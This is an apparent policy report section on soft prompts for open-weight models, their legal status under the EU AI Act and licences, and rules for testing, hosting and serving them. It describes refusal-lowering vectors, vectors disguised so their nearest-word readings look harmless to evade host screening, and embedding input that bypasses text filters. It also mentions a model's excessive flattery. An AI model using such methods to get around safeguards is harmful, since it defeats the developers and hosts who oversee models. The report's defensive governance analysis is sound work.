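A vector might also save more effort when the model is very large. Tuning anything for such a model requires expensive hardware, and an altered copy takes a long time to download. At 16 bits per number, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up 5.6 terabytes, which would take about five days to download over a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Somebody who already had the original model could avoid both the tuning and the long download by downloading a vector.

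This argument is weakened by the fact that hardly anyone with a home connection can run such a model. A data centre with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could download the altered copy in about 75 minutes. The people able to use a vector for the largest models are mostly professional teams and well-resourced actors, who need ready-made files least. Ordinary users without hardware or skill could still get unsafe answers if a company ran the model with the vector and sold access to it, but the company could offer the same service with an altered copy.

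The weights themselves don't seem to be harder to tamper with in larger models. In preliminary tests by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored about the same as, or higher than, 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Hadley calls size a logistical barrier that disappears once someone with enough hardware decides to run an altered version.

A published soft prompt most clearly saves a lot of effort in the first few days after a release, before anyone has published an altered copy. If a vector appeared on the first day and an altered copy on the third, the skilled developer in the example would save 9.5 hours by using the vector before the third day, and half an hour from then on. Hadley reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open models within days of release, so this period is probably short.

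Somebody would still have to make the soft prompt in that time. One tuned for the previous version of the model is unlikely to work well, and a person who can tune a new one on the first day could probably train an adapter that day too. The soft prompts most likely to exist at release are the developer's own, tuned for conversation, coding or protection while the model was still private. If one of these accidentally lowers refusals, it does so when there are the fewest alternatives, but the developer can test for this before anyone else has the weights.

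## Whether law and licences treat a soft prompt as a modified model

A developer that finds a problem in its own soft prompt before release can fix the prompt or withhold it. When someone else publishes the prompt, any duty to do the same depends on rules written for modified models, and it's unclear whether they apply to a file that contains none of the model's weights. The European Union has a test for when a person who modifies a model becomes legally responsible for it.

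### The European test and the compute it requires

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, on the model's provider. This is normally whoever developed the model and put it on the European market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes another developer's model also becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat that person as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly alters its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from capabilities like those of the most advanced models.

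The guidelines take it as an indication of a significant change if the modification used more than one third of the operations that went into training the original model. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's number, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

For ordinary fine-tuning, this is roughly a test of how much text the modifier used. A common estimate of training compute is

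operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so it cancels out, and the modifier would need a third as many tokens as the original developer. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 5 trillion. Each of the conversation datasets that Taraghi and colleagues used would contain about 21 million tokens, even at a generous 1,000 tokens per conversation.

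Soft prompts are just as far below the threshold. Chen and colleagues tuned their protective vectors in one hour on four A100s, a type of data-centre GPU with a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second. This gives at most

4 × 3,600 × 312 × 10¹² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

The true figure is probably lower, because GPUs rarely run at their peak. The table compares the estimate with both fallback values and with a third of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

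| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the tuning run | Time on the same four GPUs at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fallback value | 3.3 × 10²² | 7,400 | 309 days |
| One third of the example model's training | 2.4 × 10²³ | 53,000 | 6 years |
| Upper fallback value | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 742,000 | 85 years |

The guidelines leave open whether a modifier's successive changes are counted together, as the law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). Even if they were, a developer would have to tune thousands of such vectors to reach the lowest threshold.

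An adapter that removes a model's refusals can also stay far below these values. The test measures the compute used to make a change, and changing refusals takes little, so the test misses any kind of safety change that needs little compute.

### A changed model or a changed input

Someone who publishes only vectors could also argue that they haven't modified the model. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study prepared for the Commission's research centre that doesn't represent the Commission's position, gives this argument some support. It classes better prompting, and steering a model through its activations, as techniques that "do not directly modify the underlying model", whereas fine-tuning does because it changes some or all of the weights. A soft prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so by this reasoning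 it changes only the input.

Developers make soft prompts by training, often with the same examples they would use for fine-tuning. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg rank ways of customising a model by how extensive they are, with written prompts at the bottom and adapters, including LoRA, near the top. They count adapters as fine-tuning. A soft prompt is made like an adapter but used like a written prompt, so it could reasonably be classified as either fine-tuning or prompting.

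A soft prompt's legal treatment might depend more than it should on its file format. If a developer stores the vectors as extra rows in the embedding table and uploads the complete model, the upload is plainly a model with different parameters from the original. Hacker and Holweg argue that putting one's own name on a general-purpose model can be enough to become its provider, and Orrick thinks that releasing a modified model under one's own name can shift responsibility. Neither argument fits a person who uploads only a 41-kilobyte file of vectors, although both uploads can produce the same behaviour.

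A company that uses the vectors in a product will find it harder to argue that the AI Act does not apply to it. The Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are the products built on them, and the vectors are part of the system whether or not they modify the model. The company's duties depend mainly on what the product does, and are light for an ordinary chatbot but much heavier for software that screens job applicants. The Act can therefore apply to someone who uses a published soft prompt even if it does not apply to the person who published it.

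### Whether a change in refusals could be significant

Suppose that a soft prompt does count as a modification. The remaining problem is whether it could be significant without the compute.

The European Commission writes on its FAQ page that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. No realistic soft prompt would need that much. This threshold lets people tell in advance whether they would become providers. Someone tuning a soft prompt for coding knows how many GPU hours it took, but can't know how it changed the model's refusals without testing them.

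The guidelines support a broader reading, because the condition they set is a significant change, and they treat compute only as an indicator of one. Orrick reads them this way too. The Commission states that the guidelines aren't binding, that each case needs its own assessment, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If modifiers had no duties, nobody would have to assess or reduce the added risk, because the original provider didn't do the fine-tuning and a chatbot isn't a high-risk system under the Act. They conclude that some modifiers must count as providers, and they propose considering added risk as well as compute when deciding which ones. A soft prompt that made the same model produce hate speech would leave the same gap if its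 developer had no duties.

Even the broad reading requires a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A loss of refusals doesn't fit the first two well, because a soft prompt mostly affects whether the model uses abilities it already has. Systemic risk fits better, but only for very capable models. The Act presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and training the 8-billion-parameter model in the table took about 7% of that. A soft prompt that made this model answer every harmful request would therefore be hard to count as a change in systemic risk in the Act's sense.

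The way regulators measure change could also matter. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to score the original and modified models in several areas of capability and add up the differences:

distance = |original₁ − modified₁| + |original₂ − modified₂| + …

As an invented example, a model scores 5, 4, 4 and 3 in four areas. A soft prompt that removed its refusals without affecting its abilities would give a distance of 0. A badly tuned coding prompt that lowered the first score to 4 would give a distance of 1, even if the model refused exactly as before. By this measure, the coding prompt changes the model more than the prompt that removes refusals.

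Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, may change while its capabilities stay the same, and they suggest adding propensities to the comparison in future work. This addition would be essential for soft prompts, but it still wouldn't measure the effort saved.

If the publisher of a soft prompt did become a provider, their duties for most open models would cover only the modification, such as documenting the change and the data used to tune it. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from much of the documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. None of these duties includes measuring refusals. Only providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risk, and a modifier who became such a provider would also have to notify the Commission.

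A hobbyist might have no duties, because the Act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. As currently worded, the modifier test seems very unlikely to apply to someone who publishes only vectors for an ordinary open model. For a model with systemic risk, there is a real possibility that it would apply under the broad reading.

### What the original developer owes

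The modifier test doesn't apply when the model's own provider publishes the vectors. Under the guidelines, anything the provider does to the model after the main pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle, however little compute it takes, so the provider's existing duties continue.

For a model with systemic risk, the provider's duties include assessing and reducing risk throughout the model's lifecycle. A provider that released a conversation vector and ignored its effect on refusals would struggle to show that it had done this. So would a provider that moved safeguards from the weights into an optional soft prompt, since its assessment would have to consider people who leave the prompt out.

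For other open models, the exemption from documentation applies only if the provider publishes information about how to use the model, including its limitations and, where appropriate, how to configure it for its intended uses. If the intended use depends on a protective soft prompt of five vectors, instructions that don't mention it look incomplete. This is an inference from general wording, and the guidelines contain no such example.

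The original provider's duties are less clear when someone else publishes a soft prompt for its model. Orrick thinks the guidelines imply that the original provider remains responsible for modifications below the compute threshold, even though the Act gives that provider no right to information from modifiers. Hacker and Holweg object that the original provider often won't know about the modification, so imposing duties on that provider makes no sense.

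Orrick proposes that providers use contracts that require customers to report modifications, allow audits and cover any resulting fines. This could work for a company with a few hundred business customers. It is much harder with open weights, because anyone can download them, and a provider that restricts modifying or sharing the model can lose its open-source exemption. The guidelines allow proportionate, safety-oriented limits on use, but Orrick points out that they don't define which terms would qualify.

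### Changes in 2026

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to most of the models in the soft-prompt experiments.

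The EU also amended the Act in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* include later deadlines for high-risk systems, and none concerns the modifier test. (Mondaq dates the guidelines on general-purpose AI to July 2026, but the Commission published them in July 2025, so this is probably a slip and not a sign of a new version.)

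One amendment could affect some soft prompts in another way. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* that the EU now bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate material of people who haven't consented. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material if the provider hasn't taken adequate safety measures. Companies had to comply by 2 December 2026.

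This rule depends on what a system produces, so a company couldn't defend itself by showing that its soft prompt took only an hour to tune. Mondaq describes the ban as extending to images, video and audio, so it may not cover text-only models like those Taraghi and colleagues tested. The ban applies to systems, and a file of vectors is probably not a system on its own.

US rules offer little guidance on this point. The main example in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a Californian law on disclosing safety risks, which applies mainly to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The tuning run in the table used about one 22-millionth of that.

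### Whether a licence covers the vectors

A developer can also set conditions in the licence for its weights. Whether these bind the publisher of a soft prompt depends partly on whether the prompt is a derivative of the model, which is hard to determine under licences written for software. Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, defines derivative works as works based on the original, but excludes those that remain separable from it. There is a good argument that a file of vectors is separable, because it contains none of the weights and a user can remove it at any time. The argument is much weaker when the vectors are saved inside a complete copy of the model.

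Custom licences can define derivatives differently. A separate soft prompt would fall outside a definition limited to copies and altered versions of the weights, but within one that covered anything made by training with the model. A phrase such as "based on the model" could be read either way. Chae and colleagues note that a model can have a much wider range of derivatives than ordinary software, from fine-tuned models to outputs and even in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its input. Using a soft prompt is close to in-context learning.

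Chae and colleagues consider model weights less likely than source code to qualify for copyright, which requires human authorship. The same doubt applies to soft prompts, because an optimisation program calculates their vectors. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the developer has to rely on a contract, which binds only users who agreed to its terms. US courts have often declined to enforce terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice.

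A contract could still bind many publishers of soft prompts, because tuning one in the usual way requires the model's weights. If a publisher accepted a custom licence to get the weights, the licence could restrict what the publisher shares, whether or not copyright law treats a soft prompt as a derivative work.

Most popular models' licences have no such restrictions. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 307 (61.4%) used permissive licences, including 223 under Apache 2.0. Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly forbid limits on use, but it grants broad rights without requiring acceptance and lists all the conditions for redistribution. Chae and colleagues conclude that these terms don't allow a developer to add limits on use.

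Another 89 models (17.8%) had custom licences that include a use policy, as Llama's does, and 17 Gemma models (3.4%) had a separate policy. Alibaba also has a usage policy for Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but their model cards (description pages) don't mention it. Most of these models use Apache 2.0, so it is doubtful that the policy binds anyone.

Use policies also mainly restrict what people do with a model. A person who used a refusal-lowering soft prompt to commit fraud would break a policy against fraud. It is less clear that the prompt's publisher would break it, unless the policy also prohibited weakening safeguards or helping others misuse the model.

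### How often licence terms get passed on

Even clear licence terms do little if they are lost when people share files. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traces how datasets, models and applications depend on one another across Hugging Face and GitHub. It examines three permissive licences, which let people reuse the work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice.

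Of 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a notice naming the copyright holder, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, 1.5% had both.

Jewitt and colleagues then looked at applications that used one of the few models with complete documents. The applications kept the model's notice in only 121 of 2,104 model-to-application links (5.75%). The researchers searched for the exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, so they would have missed reworded notices.

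These figures cover copyright notices rather than restrictions on use, and the audit didn't measure soft prompts or adapters separately. A developer with a custom licence may take more care over its terms than one who picks "MIT" from a menu. Still, people who routinely drop a short notice seem unlikely to pass on a long use policy reliably.

This matters less for soft prompts than for altered copies of a model. Someone who downloads an altered copy never has to visit the original developer's page, and may never see the licence if the uploader left it out. The user of a soft prompt also needs the original weights, and if those come from the developer, the licence comes with them, even if the person who shared the vectors attached no terms. But the developer can't act on a violation without finding out about it, and Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open models often have no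 practical way to monitor what people do with them.

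## Release, hosting and access rules that would fit

The EU's test for modified models probably misses most soft prompts, and licence terms often get lost when people share files, so the most useful rules are those that developers, hosting sites and server operators can apply themselves. They can test a soft prompt, describe it, remove it, refuse to run it, or withhold the weights it depends on. A duty to test would help a great deal with a carelessly tuned coding prompt, but hardly at all with one tuned to remove refusals.

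### Testing the weights and the vector together

A release rule could require anyone who publishes a soft prompt to run the model on the same harmful requests with and without it, and compare the results for each category of harm. Taraghi and colleagues recommend audits by category after harmless tuning, because an average can hide a large drop in one category. The rule would mainly help with task soft prompts, whose developers may not know that refusals have changed, since anyone who lowers refusals on purpose already knows what the test will find. The comparison would also show how much protection a protective soft prompt adds.

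The test needs more requests than researchers have usually used. HEx-PHI has 30 per category. If a model answers 90% of a category safely, two runs could differ by up to 15 points by chance, compared with about 5 points with 300 requests. These figures treat the runs as independent, which somewhat overstates the noise because both use the same requests. Checking 11 categories with the usual 95% margins also gives a publisher about a one in four chance of finding an apparent fall in at least one category when nothing has changed. A sensible rule would require a second test before anyone acts on such a result.

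This test takes little compute for a small model. Running 300 requests in each of eleven categories twice produces 6,600 answers. Assuming round numbers of 300 tokens per answer and 2,000 tokens a second on one GPU, the test takes about 17 minutes. A hobbyist would find it harder to get 3,300 good test requests and a reliable judge, so a hosting site or research institute would probably have to supply both.

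A hobbyist could fairly object that this asks more of them than large developers ask of themselves. Fully assessing an open model requires testing it after deliberate tampering, but Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. It would be odd to demand safety tests for a 41-kilobyte file when the model it was tuned for has none. The developer's own tests should come first and cover learned inputs as well as changes to the weights.

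### What to put in the documentation

Rules could also require publishers to name the exact base model, describe the tuning data and report refusal rates with and without the soft prompt. The base model matters because a soft prompt can load into the wrong model without any error. For example, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-VL-8B both use embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so a file made for one has the right shape for the other.

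A useful record would identify the exact file that the publisher tested, not just the model family. According to Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and differs only in its later training. Refusals come largely from that later training, so one soft prompt could affect refusals differently in the two versions. The card's page also links to 37 quantized versions, which store the weights at lower precision.

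Most model documentation falls well short of this. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had any safety-specific content. Much of it was general, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone had tested it. More popular models didn't have fuller documentation, which suggests that user demand won't improve it. The GLM-5.3 card gives results on 16 capability benchmarks but no refusal rates.

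Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card that records which models a model descends from, how its developer aligned it and how it behaved in safety tests. A soft prompt would need only a short version. The main difficulty for honest publishers is that tuning data can be confidential, for example when a company uses its customers' conversations. They could describe the data instead of releasing it, and state whether it included any refusals, since including them may have a large effect on the result.

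Publishing refusal rates could also help people who want to get around a model's refusals. In the earlier invented example, someone who checked task soft prompts one at a time needed five hours on average to find one that lowered refusals enough. A public list of refusal rates might cut this to half an hour. But that person could already get an altered copy of a popular model working in an hour, so the list would save them only half an hour. For an obscure model with no altered copies, the publisher could make only a broad range public and send the detailed results to the hosting site.

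If a safeguard exists only in a protective soft prompt, the developer should also disclose that and report how the model behaves without the prompt. This would barely burden honest users, and it would warn builders who might otherwise leave the prompt out by accident. It would also reveal whether a developer had moved most of its model's refusals out of the weights.

A person looking for an unsafe model could learn from that disclosure, but they could find out the same thing by running the model for a few minutes. A bigger weakness is that disclosing a low refusal rate doesn't raise it. The decision to release should therefore rest on the weights alone. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* supports this, since it recommends full release only if the risk stays acceptable for both the base model and versions stripped of safeguards.

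### Why a host has to run the vector

A hosting site can't rely on a dishonest publisher's documentation, so it would have to inspect the soft prompt itself. The easiest way would be to look up the vocabulary words nearest to each vector and read the result. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) showed that the resulting text can be completely misleading about what the prompt does.

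In one study, researchers tuned soft prompts for GPT-2 on five harmless classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, while keeping the vectors close to the embeddings of a text chosen in advance. The 62 texts they used were either instructions for unrelated tasks or random sentences. On four of the five tasks, the words nearest to the tuned vectors overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, while accuracy fell by 2% or less compared with ordinary soft prompts. One soft prompt sorted news articles by topic but read as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and another rated film reviews but read as a line of code.

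This is possible because infinitely many vectors have the same nearest word, much as many places on a map have the same nearest town. Moving a vector within that region leaves the reading unchanged but can change what the model does. The mismatch was worse in larger models, since matching an arbitrary text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 0.2% in the largest. Matching was difficult with only four vectors, where the overlap stayed below 60%, so very short soft prompts may be harder to disguise.

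Khashabi and colleagues describe how a seller could exploit this. In their example, a company offers a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and shows customers a harmless reading of it, although it discriminates against a minority. Customers who try a few examples may notice nothing if none involves that group. A hosting site that tests only a few harmful requests could miss a problem in the same way.

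These experiments used small, old models and did not measure refusals. Still, they show that harmless nearest words are not evidence that a soft prompt is harmless. Newer translation methods recover more, but their descriptions are too rough to show whether a soft prompt is harmless.

Blocking unusually large vectors wouldn't work either, because it would block some of the most useful ones. The protective vectors that Chen and colleagues tuned for Llama 3.1 were, by their measure, more than 100 times as large as ordinary token embeddings.

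The host therefore has to load the vector into its base model and look at the answers. Under the same assumptions about speed, running all 330 HEx-PHI requests takes about 50 seconds per soft prompt. One GPU could get through the 1,696 soft prompts that Taraghi and colleagues counted in about a day, or all 49,982 tuned models in their count in about a month, so for small models at least, computing isn't what makes screening hard. Screening would take longer in practice because the host also has to load many different base models, some far larger than 8 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues add that new and differently built models arrive all the time.

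### Deciding what to remove

Screening is harder because a rule against soft prompts "made to lower refusals" depends on why somebody made them, while tests measure only what they do. Harmless tuning can also lower safety substantially. In Taraghi and colleagues' main experiment, the change in safety from P-tuning had a standard deviation of 10.88 points. If changes were normally distributed with that spread and an average of zero, about 18% of harmless P-tuning prompts, or about 80 of the 448 on Hugging Face, would lower safety by ten points or more. The measured average was below zero, so the true number could well be higher.

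A host that removed every soft prompt with a ten-point fall would therefore delete a lot of honest work. It would do better to put a warning on those files and let developers retune them. Removal makes more sense when a publisher advertises a soft prompt as a way around refusals, or when the prompt eliminates nearly all of them. A host could still give safety researchers access on request, since they have good reasons to study such files.

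Some publishers will try to evade the test. A soft prompt can affect some requests much more than others, so a host needs private test requests that it changes regularly. The host also has to check complete models, since a publisher can store the soft prompt's vectors as extra rows in a model's embedding table. Removing a soft prompt from one site doesn't remove copies elsewhere, though it may be enough to deter casual users.

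Image generators offer a possible precedent. A method called textual inversion learns an embedding for a new "word" that makes a generator draw a particular person, object or style, and people share these embeddings as small files, much as they share soft prompts. As of December 2026, no known study had measured how well hosts moderate these files. The closest evidence concerns modified models in general. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their rules.

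Soft prompts that change refusals may be harder to moderate than image embeddings. A reviewer can often tell from a few pictures that an embedding reproduces a real person, but may need hundreds of answers to measure a change in refusals. But software can send the test requests and label the answers automatically, which makes a first round of screening practical.

### What customers can send to a hosted model

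Companies that host open models for customers can control soft prompts more directly, because a soft prompt has no effect until someone puts it into the model's input. They can accept only text, offer soft prompts they have tested, or let customers send any embeddings.

If a host accepts only text, customers can't use soft prompts, though they could still try a written translation of one. Honest customers also lose the uses for which the chip maker NVIDIA recommends sending embeddings, which are storing frequently used prompts, using specialised embedding models and keeping sensitive text private. The privacy benefit looks doubtful for ordinary embeddings, because the operator has the model's embedding table and can look up which token each one belongs to.

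If the operator tests and approves soft prompts before use, customers keep most of the benefits of tuning, but they have to share their vectors with the operator and wait for the tests. Software support for loading soft prompts is patchy. Red Hat's documentation lists a vLLM setting for loading "prompt adapters" but marks it as deprecated. An operator can instead store approved vectors as extra rows in the embedding table, as the Carnegie Mellon and Apple team did, so customers need only ordinary text access.

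Accepting arbitrary embeddings is much riskier. Filters on customers' text can't screen vectors, although filters on the model's answers still work. With an open model, a customer could download a published soft prompt, or tune one on their own copy, and send it to a server with far better hardware. For a model that few people can run themselves, this may be the easiest way to use a soft prompt that lowers refusals. The operator can prevent this by not accepting arbitrary embeddings, even if such prompts have already been published.

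The serving software discussed here accepts only text by default. If an operator turns on vLLM's setting for embeddings, customers can place them anywhere in a chat message, according to vLLM's newer documentation. NVIDIA's NIM has a similar setting, but it works only when NIM uses vLLM, not TRT-LLM or SGLang, according to NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*. In NVIDIA's Dynamo, requests with embeddings fail unless the operator has turned the feature on.

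Operators also have an ordinary security reason to leave embedding input off. In November 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rated a vLLM bug 8.8 out of 10 for severity. According to Debian's *CVE-2025-62164*, vLLM didn't check submitted embeddings properly, so a malformed one could crash the server and might let an attacker run code on it. The first fix mostly turned the feature off by default. Operators who turned it back on could still suffer crashes, according to OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026), and NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* lists versions from 0.10.2 up to, but not including, 0.13.0 as affected. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* reports that later versions had a check, but simultaneous requests could get around it until vLLM fixed the problem in version 0.26.0.

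These bugs involve malformed data, so a server with all of them fixed can still give unsafe answers when it receives a well-formed vector that lowers refusals. Under a reasonable rule, hosts would accept text by default, offer approved soft prompts to customers who need them, and allow arbitrary embeddings only for vetted customers, with a filter on the answers. Researchers who need more freedom can usually run the open weights themselves.

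### Staging or withholding the weights

A developer can also delay or restrict the release of the weights. Outsiders can't run a soft prompt on their own machines without the weights, so this rule blocks task, protective and refusal-lowering soft prompts alike. It also has by far the biggest drawback, because it takes the model away from everyone who would have used it well.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into zones by risk. In the green zone, the developer releases the weights in full. In the yellow zone, it stages the release, limits access to vetted researchers or particular uses, or offers the model only through a server. In the red zone, it suspends the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after its weights are public, nobody can take the weights back, so the only remaining responses are those by the wider ecosystem.

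The framework also recommends testing again after any material change in the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use and agent abilities, or form of release. A developer's official soft prompt could reasonably count as a change in post-training methods, and a move from text-only access to embeddings or downloads as a change in the form of release. Someone else's soft prompt is none of these changes. The developer can't test every upload, so its tests before release have to cover the worst that other people might do.

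GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners used it in controlled environments. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* adds that Z.ai trained the model to reject malicious tasks and built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work.

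Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told The Standard that he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. Concordia AI and Z.ai co-wrote the risk framework, which presents this release as a good example, so neither is a neutral judge of the release.

The weights came out after about two weeks, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. By early September, the model's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the request screening and monitoring, just as they can leave out a protective soft prompt. Only the refusal training comes with the file. Z.ai acknowledged that it can't control how people modify the model once the weights are public. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts these temporary protections with OpenAI's and Anthropic's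 permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for security work.

Reports differ on the model's licence. DeepLearning.AI describes it as an MIT licence, while IlSoftware.it reports that companies selling access to the model need a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a certain level. If IlSoftware.it is right, Z.ai could sensibly use that review to ask whether the company lets customers send embeddings.

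Two weeks is long enough for a developer to test its own soft prompts and for partners to try to get past refusals with learned inputs, but it does nothing about soft prompts that people tune after release. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks. By that standard, soft prompts would rarely change the decision, because a model too dangerous to release with them would also be too dangerous once people fine-tuned it.

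Some forms of partial release could make soft prompts easier to use. Casper and colleagues discuss splitting a model between the user's device and the developer's server. If the device runs the first layers, the user can choose their input, including a soft prompt, and the server receives the output of those layers instead of text. The developer would keep part of the model private but lose the protection that text-only access gives.

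### Rules for all shared modifications

There is a good case against limiting these rules to soft prompts. Almost all the tuned models that Taraghi and colleagues counted used LoRA adapters, so a host that screened only soft prompts would miss nearly everything, and a publisher who wanted to avoid screening could train an adapter instead. Like soft prompts, adapters are tables of numbers that nobody can read, so a host would have to run them to screen them.

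Removing an open file also has less effect than withdrawing a hosted model. Casper and colleagues mention that OpenAI returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside tests found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A soft prompt is small enough to email, so copies would be even harder to track down. This makes testing before publication more valuable than removal afterwards.

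One rule for any published file that changes how an open model behaves would be better than separate rules for soft prompts. It would include extra instructions where soft prompts work differently, such as for servers that accept embeddings. In the largest comparison, prompt-based tuning lowered safety more often than adapters did, which may justify testing soft prompts first when resources are short. But studies disagree about LoRA, and the difference is too uncertain to support separate rules.

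The table shows which soft prompts each rule would affect.

| Rule | Task soft prompts | Protective soft prompts | Refusal-lowering soft prompts | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher tests weights and vector together | Yes | Yes, with and without the vector | No | Getting good test requests and a judge |
| Publisher documents base model, data and refusal rates | Yes | Yes | Only if the publisher is honest | Describing confidential data |
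| Developer discloses safeguards that exist only in a vector | No | Yes | No | Almost none |
| Host runs vectors and removes the worst | Warning in most cases | Rarely | Yes, on that site | Mistaken warnings and removals |
| Operator accepts only text or approved vectors | Yes, on that server | Yes, on that server | Yes, on that server | Less freedom to experiment |
| Developer stages or withholds the weights | Yes, until release | Yes, until release | Yes, until release | Delayed or lost access to the model |
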